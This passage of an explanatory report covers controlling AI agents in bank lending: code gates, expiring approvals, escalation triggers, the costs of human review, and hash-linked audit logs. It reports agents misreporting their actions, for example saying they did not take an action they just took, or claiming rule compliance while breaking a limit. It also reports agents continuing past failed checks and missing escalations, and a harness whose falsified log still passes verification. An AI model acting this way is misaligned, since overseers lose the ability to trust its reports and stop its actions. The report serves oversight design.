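TP and TN are the numbers of correct positive and negative answers, and FP and FN are the numbers of incorrect positive and negative answers. An MCC of 1 means perfect agreement with the reference answers, and 0 means no better than chance. Suppose 90 of 100 applications deserve approval. A system that approves all 100 is 90% accurate but has an MCC of 0, because it doesn't distinguish the applications that deserve approval from those that don't. The study used a version of the coefficient for five possible decisions.

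Each arrangement handled 300 cases under each of four conditions. The first figure in each cell is for the written policy alone, and the second is for the policy with the four mechanisms:

| Condition | Empty deferrals | Information score | MCC |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary cases | 27.3% → 7.4% | 0.298 → 0.766 | 0.433 → 0.884 |
| Risk scores mostly raised | 50.0% → 13.5% | 0.280 → 0.724 | 0.437 → 0.830 |
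| Information removed | 45.3% → 8.8% | 0.287 → 0.852 | 0.204 → 0.285 |
| Many cases near a threshold | 46.5% → 25.6% | 0.285 → 0.639 | 0.294 → 0.534 |

The drop in empty deferrals comes from the deferrals that the model did not write. When a gate defers a case, it fills in a template with the case's values and the threshold, and the study gives every such deferral a perfect score without applying the checklist. Among the deferrals that the model still wrote, about 41% were empty, which is no better than the 27.3% under the written policy. The overall rate was 7.4%, so the gates must have written about four in five of the deferrals.

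A perfect score is also too high for the example template, which reports that completeness is 0.112, that the minimum is 0.15 and that further documents could raise it. A loan officer would still have to work out which document to request. "The audited accounts for last year are missing" would be more useful, but a gate could produce it only if the bank's records listed each required document.

The drop in empty deferrals on ordinary cases could be due to chance. The model deferred few cases under the written policy, and the 95% confidence interval for the change runs from a drop of 51 points to a rise of 6. Only the drop in the condition with information removed was statistically significant. The improvements in the information score were significant in all four conditions, but they depend on the same perfect scores.

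The rise in MCC has a different weakness: the reference answers also come from rules. The scoring program declines cases with a risk score above 0.85, approves those below 0.3, and also uses flags and completeness. The gates apply similar thresholds to the same fields, so the two should agree. The rise confirms that code applies written thresholds more reliably than Llama 3.1 70B, an open model from 2024. It does not show that the decisions were good. A current model would probably apply the thresholds better than Llama did.

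It is also hard to tell which mechanism caused the improvement. De la Chica Rodríguez and Martí-González attribute most of it to the system's gates but never ran the system without them. Removing the text check raised empty deferrals from 7.4% to 10.9%. Letting the model generate its own options or see the random seed made less difference.

### Good explanations and wrong decisions

To create cases with missing information, the researchers lowered each completeness score and deleted one or two flags. With the four mechanisms, deferrals on these cases were more informative (0.852) than in any other condition, but MCC fell to 0.285.

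Part of this collapse comes from the study's design. The program assigned the reference answers before the researchers removed information, so a case that deserved approval when complete kept the reference answer "approve" even after losing half its information. A system that deferred the case until the information arrived would be marked wrong, although most banks would want it to defer. The high information score also comes from the design, because low completeness triggers the gates that defer cases, and those gates' templates always get full marks.

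The result still shows that the quality of explanations and the correctness of decisions need separate measurements. A manager who read only the deferrals would have thought the system was working better than ever, when only 39% of its decisions matched the reference answers.

It also points to a weakness in gates that depend on a warning. A gate that declines cases with a sanctions flag does nothing if the flag is missing. On the loan file, a missing debt could bring the ratio below 3.0, so the bank would need another gate that requires a completed search for debts before any approval.

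### Whether newer models follow the rules

Gates might be unnecessary if current models followed written rules closely enough. *ReguSim* (Luo, Jiang and colleagues, 2026) tested four recent models as traders in a simulated market. Each trader started with $100,000 and made 30 decisions over ten days. Its prompt contained the market's rules, such as a 10% limit on daily price moves or a ban on selling shares on the day of purchase. Some prompts also pressed it to maximise profit. Ordinary code checked each order and blocked any that broke a rule or exceeded the trader's cash or holdings.

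| Model | Orders blocked | Orders that broke a market rule | Decisions that led to a trade |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-6 Astra | 8.9% | 8.0% | 15.6% |
| Claude Fable 5.1 | 11.5% | 11.5% | 38.0% |
| Kimi K3 | 18.9% | 11.8% | 26.2% |

The fourth model, DeepSeek V4.1 Flash, completed too few sessions for a comparable average. Astra's figure is low partly because it placed no orders in 42.5% of its sessions. The code blocked 14.6% of Astra's orders under a prompt to be aggressive, compared with 3.2% under a prompt to be conservative. Adding details that the standard prompt left out, such as how many shares the trader had bought that day, made little visible difference to Astra or Fable.

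An LLM trader can cite a rule and break it in the same order. DeepSeek V4 Pro, an older model, wrote that a stock had risen 15.4%, well beyond the 10% limit. It then tried to sell 900 shares at that price and wrote that the order complied with all the rules.

The written rules still helped. When Luo and colleagues removed them from the older model's prompt, the share of its orders that broke a market rule rose from 10.0% to 21.7%. A bank that uses gates also has good reason to keep its lending policy in the agent's instructions, because the agent will waste less time on proposals that the gates block.

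Another possible substitute for a gate is a second model that checks each order. Luo and colleagues gave the four models 256 recorded orders from DeepSeek V4 Pro, half of which the code had blocked, and asked whether the system should accept them. They varied what the checking model received:

| Wrongly accepted, out of the blocked orders | Rules, portfolio and order | Trader's reasons added | Reasons and an instruction to check each limit | Reasons and the code's decision |
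|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-6 Astra | 11.9% | 14.8% | 12.9% | 0.8% |
| Claude Fable 5.1 | 6.2% | 14.8% | 1.6% | 0.0% |
| Kimi K3 | 20.3% | 17.6% | 17.0% | 0.9% |
| DeepSeek V4.1 Flash | 17.5% | 18.3% | 15.7% | 14.2% |

The first condition tests whether a model can apply the rules by itself. The second tests whether the trader's explanation sways it, and the third tests whether an explicit instruction to check helps. The last condition gives the model the right answer, so it tests only whether the model uses that answer.

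Fable made more than twice as many errors when given the trader's reasons, and an instruction to check the cash, holdings and limits removed most of its errors. Neither change had a statistically clear effect on the other models. In Khatchadourian's banking test, a specialised judge also made more errors when given the agent's reasoning. DeepSeek V4.1 Flash accepted about one in seven blocked orders even when its prompt included the decision to block the order.

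The checking models never missed a breach of the price limit or the resale ban. Nearly all their errors were on orders that exceeded the trader's cash or holdings. When the trader's reasons were included, Fable accepted 18 of 32 such orders. Catching these orders takes one multiplication or comparison, which code does correctly every time. Checking whether 3.2 is above 3.0 is the same kind of task, so there is little reason to give it to a second model.

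### Permission that expires

A valid approval can go out of date before the bank acts on it. Suppose a senior officer approves the manufacturer's loan at a ratio of 3.2. Before the bank pays out the loan, the auditors revise the manufacturer's earnings from $2.0 million to $1.6 million, so the ratio becomes 6.4 / 1.6 = 4.0.

A simple gate at the payment stage would not catch this. It would check only that a loan with a ratio above 3.0 has a senior officer's approval on file, which this loan does. The payment would go through, although the officer approved a ratio of 3.2 and never saw the ratio of 4.0.

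Bhadane, Yerramsetti and colleagues (2026), in *Runtime Control for AI Agents*, deal with this by separating an approval from an allowance. An approval is a decision by a person or an authorised agent. An allowance is permission from the control software to carry out the action now. On the loan file, their design would work as follows:

1. When the officer approves the loan, the software records every input to the decision: the debt, the earnings, the limit, the version of the policy and the officer's authority.
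2. If all requirements hold, the software issues an allowance tied to those inputs.
3. Every new event goes into a log that nobody can edit, only extend. When the revised earnings arrive, they change a recorded input, so the allowance lapses.
4. Just before the payment, the program that holds the payment credentials checks whether the allowance is still current. The system lets no new event into the log between this check and the payment.
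5. Because the allowance has lapsed, the program holds the payment. The software evaluates the case again and returns it to the senior officer.

If the auditors restore the $2.0 million figure a day later, the old allowance stays lapsed, because the log still contains the intervening change. A new telephone number for the manufacturer does not affect the allowance, because the number was not an input to the decision.

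This selectivity saves a lot of work. Bhadane and colleagues invented five cases in which 10 to 20 irrelevant events followed each approval. Tying the allowance to the whole file caused 74 repeat decisions, compared with none when it was tied to the recorded inputs. But the list of inputs must be complete. If the officer also relied on a contract with the manufacturer's largest customer and nobody recorded it, the allowance would stay in force even after the manufacturer lost that contract.

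### Authority, reversibility and eight kinds of failure

Stale approvals are one of eight failures that the design distinguishes. The usual response to each depends on what is wrong:

| Failure | Example from the loan file | Usual response |
|---|---|---|
| Unauthorised commitment | A junior officer approves the loan at 3.2 | Escalate |
| Stale decision | The bank pays out on an approval based on the old earnings | Hold and decide again |
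| Incomplete evidence | The audited accounts are missing | Request them |
| Ungrounded assessment | The memo mentions "one minor issue" when the file records three | Monitor or escalate |
| Prohibited commitment | The bank may not lend to this type of company at all | Deny |
| Unclear rule | It is uncertain which version of the policy applies | Pause |
| Summary in place of facts | The bank keeps the memo and discards the figures behind it | Store facts and the agent's statements separately |
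| Bypass | An employee changes the loan database directly | None, because the software never sees the action |

The unauthorised commitment shows why access to a tool is different from authority. The junior officer's login may work for every loan because the bank's systems usually grant access by role, but the officer's authority to approve this loan depends on its ratio, which can change from one day to the next. An agent using the officer's login has the same access as the officer and no more authority.

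The software's response should be stricter when an action is harder to reverse. An engineer, not the agent, labels each action in advance as reversible, compensable or irreversible. A draft memo is reversible because the bank can edit it. A wrongly charged fee is compensable because the bank can refund it. A loan payment that the manufacturer has already spent is irreversible in practice. If the memo's assessment seems doubtful, the software might let the agent keep drafting under observation, but it would escalate before paying out the loan.

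Bhadane and colleagues tested the design on 42 scripted cases, 27 with a failure and 15 without. They wrote each case as a list of events, with no live agent, and compared their design with a system that checks each action once and never again. By the end of the cases, 23 actions should not have gone ahead:

| | Checked once | Tied to recorded inputs |
|---|---|---|
| Actions that took effect but should not have, out of 23 | 15 | 1 |
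| Actions sent to a person, out of 43 | 5 | 14 |
| Cases without a failure held unnecessarily, out of 15 | 0 | 1 |

The one action that got through was valid when the system sent it, but the case changed before the action took effect. The unnecessary hold happened when an amount changed but stayed within the same approval limit.

This shows little more than that the design does what its authors intended. They wrote the cases and the rules, and they chose a comparison system that could not notice changes. A gate that rechecked the rules before each action would catch many of the same cases, as they acknowledge, though not the manufacturer's. Two of the four authors have email addresses at a company called RunCtrl, so they appear to have a commercial interest in the idea. The near tripling of referrals may be the more realistic result, because a bank would need enough senior officers to handle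 them.

### What gates cannot do

A gate cannot check whether a well-supported assessment is right. Suppose the agent writes that the manufacturer can carry a ratio of 4.0 because it has a large order book. Code can check that the orders are in the file, that the total is correct and that a senior officer has signed. The officer has to judge whether the customers will pay on time, and if that judgement is wrong, the loan will still pass every gate.

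A gate also cannot apply a rule that nobody has encoded. If the bank's credit committee decided to stop lending to companies that depend on a single customer, an officer who knew of the decision would refuse the next such application, but the gates would let it through until someone encoded the rule. Some rules cannot be encoded at all, such as "Take particular care with family businesses", which may be sensible advice to an officer but contains no condition that a program could check.

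A gate works only on actions that pass through it, which is its hardest limit to manage. An agent that can write and run code might contact the payment system directly. Kaptein and colleagues treat complete interception as an assumption about how the system is built, which no rule inside the gate can guarantee. The most dependable protection is to give the payment credentials only to the program behind the gate, so the agent has no other way to move money. The bank would also have to list every route by which someone can approve or pay a loan, including old software and emergency access for staff. It may not find them all, but regularly comparing the loan database with the gate's log would reveal any approval that bypassed the gate.

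## Escalation and human review

A gate can hold the manufacturer's loan until a senior officer signs, but it can't ensure that the officer reads the accounts. If the officer signs whatever the agent sends, the loan passes the gate with little added protection.

Escalation means passing a case to a person with the authority to decide it. Deferral means postponing the decision until specified information arrives. If the audited accounts are missing, the agent should defer and ask for them. If the file is complete and the ratio is 3.2, the agent should escalate because it lacks only the authority to approve.

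### Three jobs called "human in the loop"

"Human in the loop" can mean at least three jobs: approving every decision before it takes effect, deciding the cases that the system refers, and being accountable for the system as a whole. In June 2026 the Financial Stability Board (FSB), which sets international standards for financial regulation, published draft guidance that distinguishes more kinds of oversight. According to the law firm Freshfields, the draft identifies six, including direct approval of every decision and human review of exceptions only.

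A person in any of these jobs controls the agent only with the right knowledge and powers:

| Job | What the person must know | What the person must be able to do | Who does it at the bank |
|---|---|---|---|
| Approve every case | The facts and the rule behind this decision | Open the sources, take enough time, and reject the recommendation | A senior officer who signs each loan |
| Decide referred cases | Why the system referred the case and what remains unsettled | Obtain missing facts and make the decision | A senior officer who receives only loans above 3.0 |
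| Answer for the system | What the agent may do and how often it is wrong, including in cases nobody reviewed | Change its limits, pay for more reviewers, or switch it off | The head of lending |

An officer who decides only the cases the agent refers has no control over the others, such as a loan whose ratio looks like 2.9 because the agent missed a debt. Someone therefore has to review a random sample of the loans the agent did not refer.

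The AI Act's oversight duty requires that someone have the power to override an output. The head of lending can change the agent but usually hears about a particular loan too late to stop it, so this job alone would not provide that power. In its June draft, the FSB makes boards and senior managers responsible for AI and suggests that they might prohibit some uses, such as fully automated decisions in critical business areas. It also wants the people who test and audit AI to be independent of those who develop it. Without such tests, the head of lending would be responsible for the agent's errors without knowing how often it makes them.

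### When a review pays

Let p be the chance that the agent's decision is wrong, L the loss from a wrong decision, d the share of errors that a reviewer catches, and c the cost of a review. A review pays for itself if:

p × d × L > c

Suppose the agent is wrong 2% of the time, an error costs $50,000 and a review costs $80. The expected loss without a review is 0.02 × $50,000 = $1,000 per case. The value of the review then depends on the reviewer:

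| Share of errors caught | Expected saving per case | Saving minus the $80 cost |
|---|---|---|
| 60% | $600 | $520 |
| 8% | $80 | $0 |
| 5% | $50 | −$30 |

An $80 review is worth paying for here even if the reviewer is mediocre, but not if the reviewer approves nearly everything. If an error costs $50,000 and the reviewer catches 60% of errors, a review pays for itself whenever the chance of an error is above 80 / (0.6 × 50,000), or about 0.27%.

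Reviewers also reverse correct decisions. If the officer wrongly rejects 3% of the agent's correct decisions, and each rejection costs the bank $5,000 in lost business, that adds 0.98 × 0.03 × $5,000 = $147 to the average cost of a review. The net saving at a 60% catch rate falls from $520 to $373 per case. At a 20% catch rate, the bank would lose $27 per case.

Reviewing fewer cases can save more if it gives the reviewer more time for each one. Suppose the bank handles 1,000 loans with 20 errors, and a fixed rule picks out 200 loans that contain 16 of them:

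| What the officers review | Catch rate | Errors caught | Saving minus the cost of reviews |
|---|---|---|---|
| All 1,000 loans | 60% | 12 | $520,000 |
| All 1,000 loans, in a hurry | 40% | 8 | $320,000 |
| The 200 selected loans | 60% | 9.6 | $464,000 |

Reviewing every loan is best if the officers stay equally careful. If the heavier load pushes their catch rate below about 54%, the bank does better when they review only the selected loans.

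The calculation covers only the bank's own money, not the harm to applicants whom the bank wrongly refuses. If the bank's policy requires a review, as it does for the manufacturer, the bank must carry it out whatever the result of the calculation.

### Over-reliance on the agent's advice

The catch rates of 60% and 5% are illustrations. A bank cannot calculate its own rate from routine casework, because it sees only how often officers overrule the agent. If officers correctly overrule it in 12 of 1,000 cases, they may have caught 12 of 20 errors (60%) or 12 of 240 (5%).

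Automation bias makes the lower figure plausible. *Governed Agentic Process Automation* (Pacella, Papadia and Giliberti, 2026) cites research on this bias and warns that a fluent explanation and a plausible risk label can hide that a mandatory approval is missing. Professional training doesn't remove the problem. In *Noland v. Land of the Free*, lawyers on both sides apparently overlooked the invented authorities.

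The bank could measure its catch rate by planting errors. It might put 50 files with known faults, such as a limit from the old policy or a missing debt, among the officers' ordinary work, and withdraw them before any decision took effect. If the officers caught 30 of the 50, the estimated catch rate would be 60%, with a 95% confidence interval of roughly 46% to 74%. That would rule out a rate of 5% but not 50%. The bank should report each kind of fault separately, because an officer who spots wrong arithmetic may still miss an outdated policy.

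The bank could also use planted errors to test what helps officers catch mistakes. It could show officers the linked passages instead of a summary, or have them work out who may approve the loan before they see the agent's answer. The second change may help, since agents' reasons misled some of the judging models in tests by Khatchadourian and by Luo and colleagues. People may react differently from models, so the bank would need to compare two groups of officers on the same planted errors.

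### Agents that continue after a failed check

If the bank reviews only some cases, it may rely on the agent to recognise when to stop. *DMAIC-Bench* (Peng, Cheng and colleagues, 2026) tested this on 13 models with 97 tasks from industrial quality control. DMAIC stands for define, measure, analyse, improve and control, the stages of a standard method for improving a process.

The method has explicit rules about when an analysis may continue. For example, an engineer must check the gauge before studying a product's measurements. The gauge may contribute no more than 30% of the variation in the study and must distinguish at least five categories. If it fails, the later results are invalid even if every calculation is right.

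The agents had to discover for themselves which checks failed. Peng and colleagues generated paired sets of data for 40 decision points. Each point called for proceeding in one version and for stopping or changing course in the other, so an agent could not score well by always stopping. On average, the models took the right route in 92% of the cases that called for proceeding and 19% of the cases that did not. No model exceeded 25% in the cases that did not.

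The agents often took the wrong route even when they reported the result of a check correctly. They reported it correctly in 272 of the decisions not to proceed, but took the right route in only 71 of those. In 174 of the other 201, the failed check appears in the record before the forbidden analysis. On the loan file, an agent making the same error would note that the debt schedule doesn't match the accounts, then divide the debt by the earnings anyway.

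The 19% figure understates the quality of the agents' reports because the scoring counted any forbidden calculation as an error, even if the agent left the result out of its report. Peng and colleagues therefore had certified quality experts examine reports from 11 of the agents, covering 40 decisions not to proceed and 20 decisions to proceed. The experts' verdicts imply that the agents acted on invalid evidence in their reports for 47% of the decisions not to proceed (interval 31% to 61%). By the experts' standard, the agents were right on 50% of the decisions not to proceed and 75% of the decisions to proceed, a much smaller gap than under the original scoring.

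The agents may have continued because they thought they had to finish the task. In a second condition, the instructions said that a justified stop counted as completion and that an invalid continuation would earn nothing. These are the results for three models, with all 248 decisions to proceed in the right-hand column:

| Model | Correct when it should not proceed | Correct when it should proceed |
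|---|---|---|
| GPT-6 Astra | 23% → 79% | 82% → 67% |
| Claude Fable 5.1 | 17% → 44% | 81% → 81% |
| DeepSeek V4 Pro | 23% → 23% | 79% → 77% |

With permission to stop, Astra became much better at stopping when it should, but it also made more errors when it should have continued. Twelve of the 13 models still made the right decision in fewer than half of the cases where they should not have proceeded. A bank that adds "stop if in doubt" to its instructions should therefore count the sound cases the agent gets wrong as well as the bad ones it now catches.

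The test covers only factory problems. No people attempted the same tasks, so it does not show whether agents stop less reliably than engineers. The wording of the instructions also matters. In 16 further tasks, which came from genetics and included a written protocol, three OpenAI models correctly stopped at 62 of 72 points. Nine of the ten errors again came after the model had computed the check correctly. The design of the harness may matter even more. In 40 of the 49 industrial tasks that required a stop or a change of course, the agent already had the data for the forbidden analysis. A bank could instead have its harness withhold the division tool until the debt schedule matches the accounts.

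### Missed escalations

The agent in *DMAIC-Bench* had to stop or change course, and a healthcare agent may also have to decide who should act next. *Auditing Escalation Reliability in Healthcare LLM Agents* (Zheng, Yao and colleagues, 2026) uses 400 episodes built from 40 handwritten scenarios. Each scenario has five versions, each worded in two ways: complete information, a missing fact, an outdated summary, a conflict, and a warning sign that arrives after the request.

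The agent could answer, ask for clarification, decline, or escalate. With a routine request for a repeat prescription, it should answer. If the dose is missing, it should ask, and if alarming symptoms arrive afterwards, it should escalate. Zheng and colleagues tested five small open models on 320 of the episodes, of which 100 required escalation. The instructions told the models to look for these problems and warned that a missed escalation was worse than an unnecessary one:

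| Model | Correct with complete information | Correct with a conflict | Escalations missed | Missed after an outside check |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3 1.7B | 91% | 0% | 97% | 16% |
| Qwen3 4B | 91% | 12% | 46% | 16% |
| Qwen3.5 9B | 97% | 78% | 32% | 24% |
| Llama 3.2 3B | 70% | 41% | 90% | 16% |
| Gemma 3 4B | 53% | 84% | 48% | 12% |

A high score on tidy cases was a poor predictor of whether a model would escalate. Some models chose a cautious but wrong action. Llama asked for clarification in 70% of the episodes that required escalation. Gemma also asked for clarification when a patient wanted more thyroid medication, even though it recognised the patient's signs of excess thyroid hormone.

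The models' stated confidence averaged 83% to 95% and was almost the same for right and wrong decisions. When Zheng and colleagues tuned a rule to escalate at low confidence, the best version changed none of the models' actions.

The outside check in the last column combined confidence with three searches of the text:

R = w₁(1 − confidence) + w₂C + w₃M + w₄H

C, M and H are each 1 if the search finds words that suggest a conflict, missing information or a high risk, respectively, and 0 otherwise. The weights w came from separate development cases. A high R forces an escalation, while a middling R changes an answer to a request for clarification. These rules reduced missed escalations to between 12% and 24%, but also escalated 7% to 17% of the episodes that did not require escalation.

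The searches were fragile. In a follow-up test, they matched all 30 phrases but none of the 30 paraphrases, such as "dyspnea" for "shortness of breath". One search for a numb arm matched the words "pharmacy, lot number". A single author decided which actions were right, without review by clinicians, and the test episodes were based on only 32 scenarios. No large commercial model was tested.

Escalation does not require word searches if the policy defines the trigger using data the organisation already has. Pacella and colleagues studied account setup for new employees, where policy required a person to approve 43 of 166 profiles. Qwen2.5 identified the elevated risk but sent none of the 43 for approval. Llama 3.1 sent all 43, along with others that did not need approval.

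Their remedy ranks the possible actions from least to most strict and has the software carry out whichever is stricter, the model's proposal or the policy's minimum. With this rule, both models sent all 43 profiles for approval. The perfect result is unsurprising, since policy determined both the minimum and the right answer. The rule can't correct false inputs or remove Llama's unnecessary referrals. For the manufacturer's loan, the gate on ratios above 3.0 already sets such a minimum.

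A trigger can also test for the wrong thing. In *Evaluating Bounded Autonomy in Regulated Agentic AI*, Sarkar (2026) built a test for agents that answer questions about UK financial rules and must escalate some of them, such as requests for a legal opinion. Software outside the agent blocked and escalated any answer without a citation, whether or not the question required escalation. With a very simple program in place of a language model, this raised the share of required escalations that were made from 0% to 67% and cut unsafe actions from 33% to 8%.

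That test had only 12 tasks. About a quarter required escalation, so 67% probably means two out of three. Sarkar also ran Qwen2.5 3B twice on eight tasks with the same settings. It made all the required escalations in one run and half of them in the other, probably a difference of one task. Extra training appeared to make escalation worse in one run and better in the other. As Sarkar emphasises, the test is far too small to rank models or training methods. Its labels also came from templates that Sarkar wrote without a compliance expert.

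The outside software never intervened in either run with Qwen because the model cited something in every answer and so always passed the citation check. A bank that escalated only memos without sources would miss the memo that cites page 14 of the old policy.

### Rules that need a person's judgement

A fixed trigger, like a gate, works only for conditions that code can check. A single rule may combine such a condition with one that needs judgement. For example, if a firm must disclose material conflicts of interest within three business days, code can compare the dates but can't determine whether a conflict is material.

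Some systems have a model sort the conditions. *Not Self-Decidable* (Rhodes, 2026) tested whether models can do this reliably. Claude Sonnet, Claude Opus, GPT-4o and Llama 3.1 70B each labelled 832 conditions from six sources, including the EU AI Act, guidance from the US securities regulator FINRA, and the rules of a deployed credit agent.

Rhodes used Cohen's kappa to measure agreement between pairs of models. Kappa is 1 for perfect agreement and 0 for agreement no better than chance. It was 0.92 to 0.99 on conditions with an obvious answer, but 0.20 to 0.50 on the regulatory text.

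Labelling a judgement as something code can check is the more dangerous mistake, because the case then never reaches a person. GPT-4o did this with 1% of the judgement conditions in the regulatory text but 71% of those in the credit agent's rules. A bank that tested it only on statutes would therefore have judged it the most cautious of the four models. Even the best model, Claude Opus, made this mistake 29% of the time on the credit agent's rules.

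Requiring all four models to agree did not solve the problem. They unanimously labelled 41 of the credit agent's 73 conditions as checkable, and seven of those labels were wrong. The wording of such rules can make them look checkable with a simple lookup. For example, one rule forbids the agent to mark a customer's consent as logged without explicit consent. The agent fills in that field itself, so a lookup would only confirm what the agent had written.

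Rhodes's alternative is to write the check and test it. The check must read only fields that the agent can't edit, and its result must change when those fields change but not when the record is only reworded. This method accepted 20 conditions, three of them wrongly. It made fewer mistakes than the unanimous vote mainly because it accepted fewer conditions. The share of acceptances that were wrong was almost the same, at 15% compared with 17% for the vote.

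The credit agent's rules contained only 24 judgement conditions, so the percentages are rough. The four models are also old, but a newer reasoning model did worse, mislabelling 92% of those conditions. A model labelled the regulatory text, but the four models also disagreed on 53 FINRA rules that a person had sorted.

A bank's lending policy is short enough for compliance staff to sort its conditions by hand whenever it changes. An automated gate can check "The ratio is above 3.0", but an officer should judge "The borrower depends too heavily on one customer", even if a model predicts with high confidence that counting the customers would be enough.

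### Regulators' doubts about human approval

In May 2026, some regulators questioned whether having a person in the loop is a good control at all. Executives at the Bank of England and the FSB suggested that retaining overall accountability was more important, Alexander reports in *Regulators question human-in-the-loop as AI governance tool* (2026). The industry had made a similar complaint to the Bank in February, according to Jakubowski's *BoE told ‘human-in-the-loop’ model is breaking down as AI scales* (2026).

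According to the FSB's June draft, as firms use more agents, people can't realistically monitor the agents' decisions in real time. An agent may take hundreds of intermediate steps and make a mistake in any of them, so effective monitoring may require another AI system. Approving only the final result is less work, but there can still be too many results to check properly. An officer who has to sign 300 memos in a seven-and-a-half-hour day has 90 seconds for each, which isn't enough time to open the accounts. The signature may then do harm, because colleagues will assume that someone has checked the loan.

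Accountability mostly works after the event. If the bank pays out $6.4 million on a junior officer's approval, the head of lending can accept the blame and change the agent, but may not get the money back. An approver can stop that payment beforehand, and doesn't have to follow hundreds of steps to do so, because the authority to approve the manufacturer's loan depends on only a few facts. An officer may also know something relevant that no gate checks.

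The FSB's final guidance, published in October, moved towards this view. The Express Tribune's *Global financial watchdog calls for more human oversight of agentic AI* (2026) reports that the guidance calls for more intensive human oversight in higher-risk uses and clear, risk-based triggers for when an agent must seek approval. The FSB also dropped a recommendation to treat AI as "synthetic employees" and warned that agents may interpret their goals in unexpected ways.

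The doubts about human review are convincing for large volumes of small decisions, where a bank would do better to review a sample and hold a manager responsible for the results. They are much weaker for a $6.4 million loan, because such loans are few and a mistake is expensive and hard to reverse. The triggers for escalation should be fixed rules on data that the agent can't edit, since agents often continue when they should stop.

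The bank also has to limit referrals to what its officers can handle. If $80 pays for about 40 minutes of a senior officer's time, one officer can review 11 files a day. If the triggers refer 30 files a day, the bank needs more officers or has to make some applicants wait. Cutting each review to 15 minutes would lower the catch rate that justified the reviews.

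## Audit records and monitoring

Suppose the manufacturer defaults two years after a senior officer approves its loan, and an auditor asks who approved it, under which policy and on what figures. By then the officer may have left and the bank may have replaced the model, so the answers have to come from records.

### Logs, explanations and audit evidence

A log is the record a system produces as it runs. An explanation is the text a model writes about its own decision. Audit evidence is a set of records from which an outsider can establish what the bank decided, who decided it, and which facts and rules the decision was based on.

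| | Example from the loan file | What it establishes |
|---|---|---|
| Log | "14:02, approval recorded, no error" | The harness wrote this entry |
| Explanation | "I referred this loan because its ratio is above the limit" | The model wrote this sentence |
| Audit evidence | The log entry, the officer's signed approval, the policy register and the payment record, which all agree | A senior officer approved this loan under the current policy before the bank paid it out |

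An agent's account of its actions can contradict the log. Huyut (2026), in *The Harness Is the Model*, ran four open-weight models through 3,120 customer conversations in a simulated bank and compared their messages with their actions. In 26% of the cases where an agent broke a rule, it told the customer it had not taken the action it had just taken. A supervisor who read only the conversation in these cases would have recorded a correct refusal. The figure comes from an exploratory analysis by two AI judges with a human check, and stronger models may do this less often.

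A log is better evidence than an explanation, but it is still one program's account of its own work.

### The fields of a decision record

*Separation of Duties for Privileged LLM Agents* (2026) cites guidance that a record should include the agent's identity, the person who authorised the action, the data accessed and the result of the policy check. The system should create the record when each event happens, because a record that it reconstructs at the end may repeat the agent's own account. For the manufacturer's loan, the record might contain:

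| Field | Entry |
|---|---|
| Case facts, with versions | Debt of $6.4 million (debt schedule, version 2); earnings of $2.0 million (audited accounts, version 1) |
| Rule applied | Current lending policy, limit of 3.0, in force on the day of the decision |
| Actors and their authority | The agent, with its model and harness versions, may refer loans; the senior officer may approve loans above 3.0 |
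| Tool calls | Searches for debt, earnings and the limit, and the division that gave 3.2, each with its inputs, result and time |
| Approvals | The officer approved total debt of $6.4 million for this borrower, at a ratio of 3.2 |
| Outcome | Loan approved, with the reference number of the payment |

The approval entry needs to include the figures the officer approved, because "Officer clicked approve" would not show whether the officer had agreed to this amount or to an earlier, smaller one.

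A record can be full even when the decision was bad. Theodorakopoulos and Theodoropoulou (2026), in *Auditable LLM Autonomy for Operational Decision-Making*, call a record complete if a reviewer can reconstruct the decision from it, and sufficient if it shows that the decision was supportable at the time. If the agent had used the old limit of 3.5, every field could be filled in and the record would show the mistake.

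### What linked hashes can and cannot show

Organisations often protect records with a hash function, which turns a text of any length into a short string. The same text always gives the same string, and finding a different text that gives it is practically impossible. Shaw (2026), in *No Decision Without a Record*, links records with the formula:

h(i) = SHA-256(h(i−1) ‖ e(i))

Here e(i) is the i-th record in a fixed format, h(i) is its hash, SHA-256 is a standard hash function, and ‖ joins two texts. On the loan file, the links would work like this:

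1. The software joins a fixed starting value to the first record, the policy lookup, and computes h(1).
2. It joins h(1) to the second record, the officer's approval, and computes h(2). It then joins h(2) to the payment record and computes h(3).
3. Someone later changes the limit in the first record from 3.0 to 3.5. The changed record gives a different hash, which does not match the stored h(1).
4. If that person also replaces h(1), then h(2) no longer matches. Hiding the change means recomputing every later hash.
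5. An outside party that kept a copy of the original h(3) can see that the recomputed chain ends in a different value.

The last step matters because anyone who controls the whole log can recompute the hashes. Deletion of the newest record can also go undetected, since no later hash covers it. *A Five-Plane Reference Architecture for Runtime Governance of Production AI Agents* (Tallam, 2026) reports 2,000 trials that each deleted one random record from a log. Linked hashes exposed 88.2% of the deletions and missed only those of the last record. A separate attestation of the latest hash raised detection to 100%. In a log of 1,000 records, a random deletion would have a 1 in 1,000 chance of hitting the last one, but someone hiding a decision they had just made would target that record.

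Records can also disappear by accident. Shaw set a database to confirm entries before they had reached the disk, then crashed it in five runs. The database lost seven decisions the software had already sent out, but every chain still passed verification because the shorter chain was intact. The remedy is to write the record first and withhold the answer if the write fails. Shaw tested this design with 13 kinds of fault and 155,946 requests, and every decision the software returned had exactly one record. The product's default setting lets an action run without a recorded decision and notes the gap, so a bank would have to choose the stricter setting.

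Linked hashes cannot show that a record was true when the software wrote it. *Hearsay* (Dai, Yang and colleagues, 2026) made a harness falsify its own log by leaving out a model reply in 14 runs and inventing a sentence in 14 others. The hash chain passed verification in all 28 runs. If the agent read a limit of 3.5 and the harness recorded 3.0, the chain would still pass.

### A record from a second source

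Careful reading is a poor way to find such faults. Dai and colleagues altered one detail in each of 115 records of programming tasks and asked people to judge the altered and original versions. Groups of three readers, deciding by majority vote, caught 37% of the altered records and wrongly suspected 10% of the originals. One AI reader caught 85% but wrongly suspected 42% of the originals.

Comparing the log with a second record worked much better. Dai and colleagues kept a separate ledger of the messages between the harness and the model, then looked for entries that appeared in only one of them. In a test with rules fixed beforehand, this method detected 64 of 66 alterations and raised no false alarms on 84 clean records. It also showed that SWE-agent, a widely used programming harness, had omitted some of the model's tool calls from its log in 19 of 28 ordinary runs. None of the 16 agent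 frameworks they examined keeps a record that an outsider can check without trusting the framework.

A bank could use an existing system, such as its payment system, as the second source, as long as the team that runs the agent cannot edit that system. *HANSARD* (2026) proposes numbering the entries on every watched channel so that a missing entry leaves a visible gap.

The bank also has to state what its records are supposed to prove. Zhao (2026), in *Auditable Claims about AI Agents*, points out that the AI Act's logging duty does not specify which records would settle a particular claim. A claim is auditable when it names the policy and its version, the actions and period it covers, the records needed and who writes them, and the rule for reaching a verdict. "A senior officer approved every loan above 3.0 that we paid out in March" could then have three results:

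| Verdict | What the auditor finds |
|---|---|
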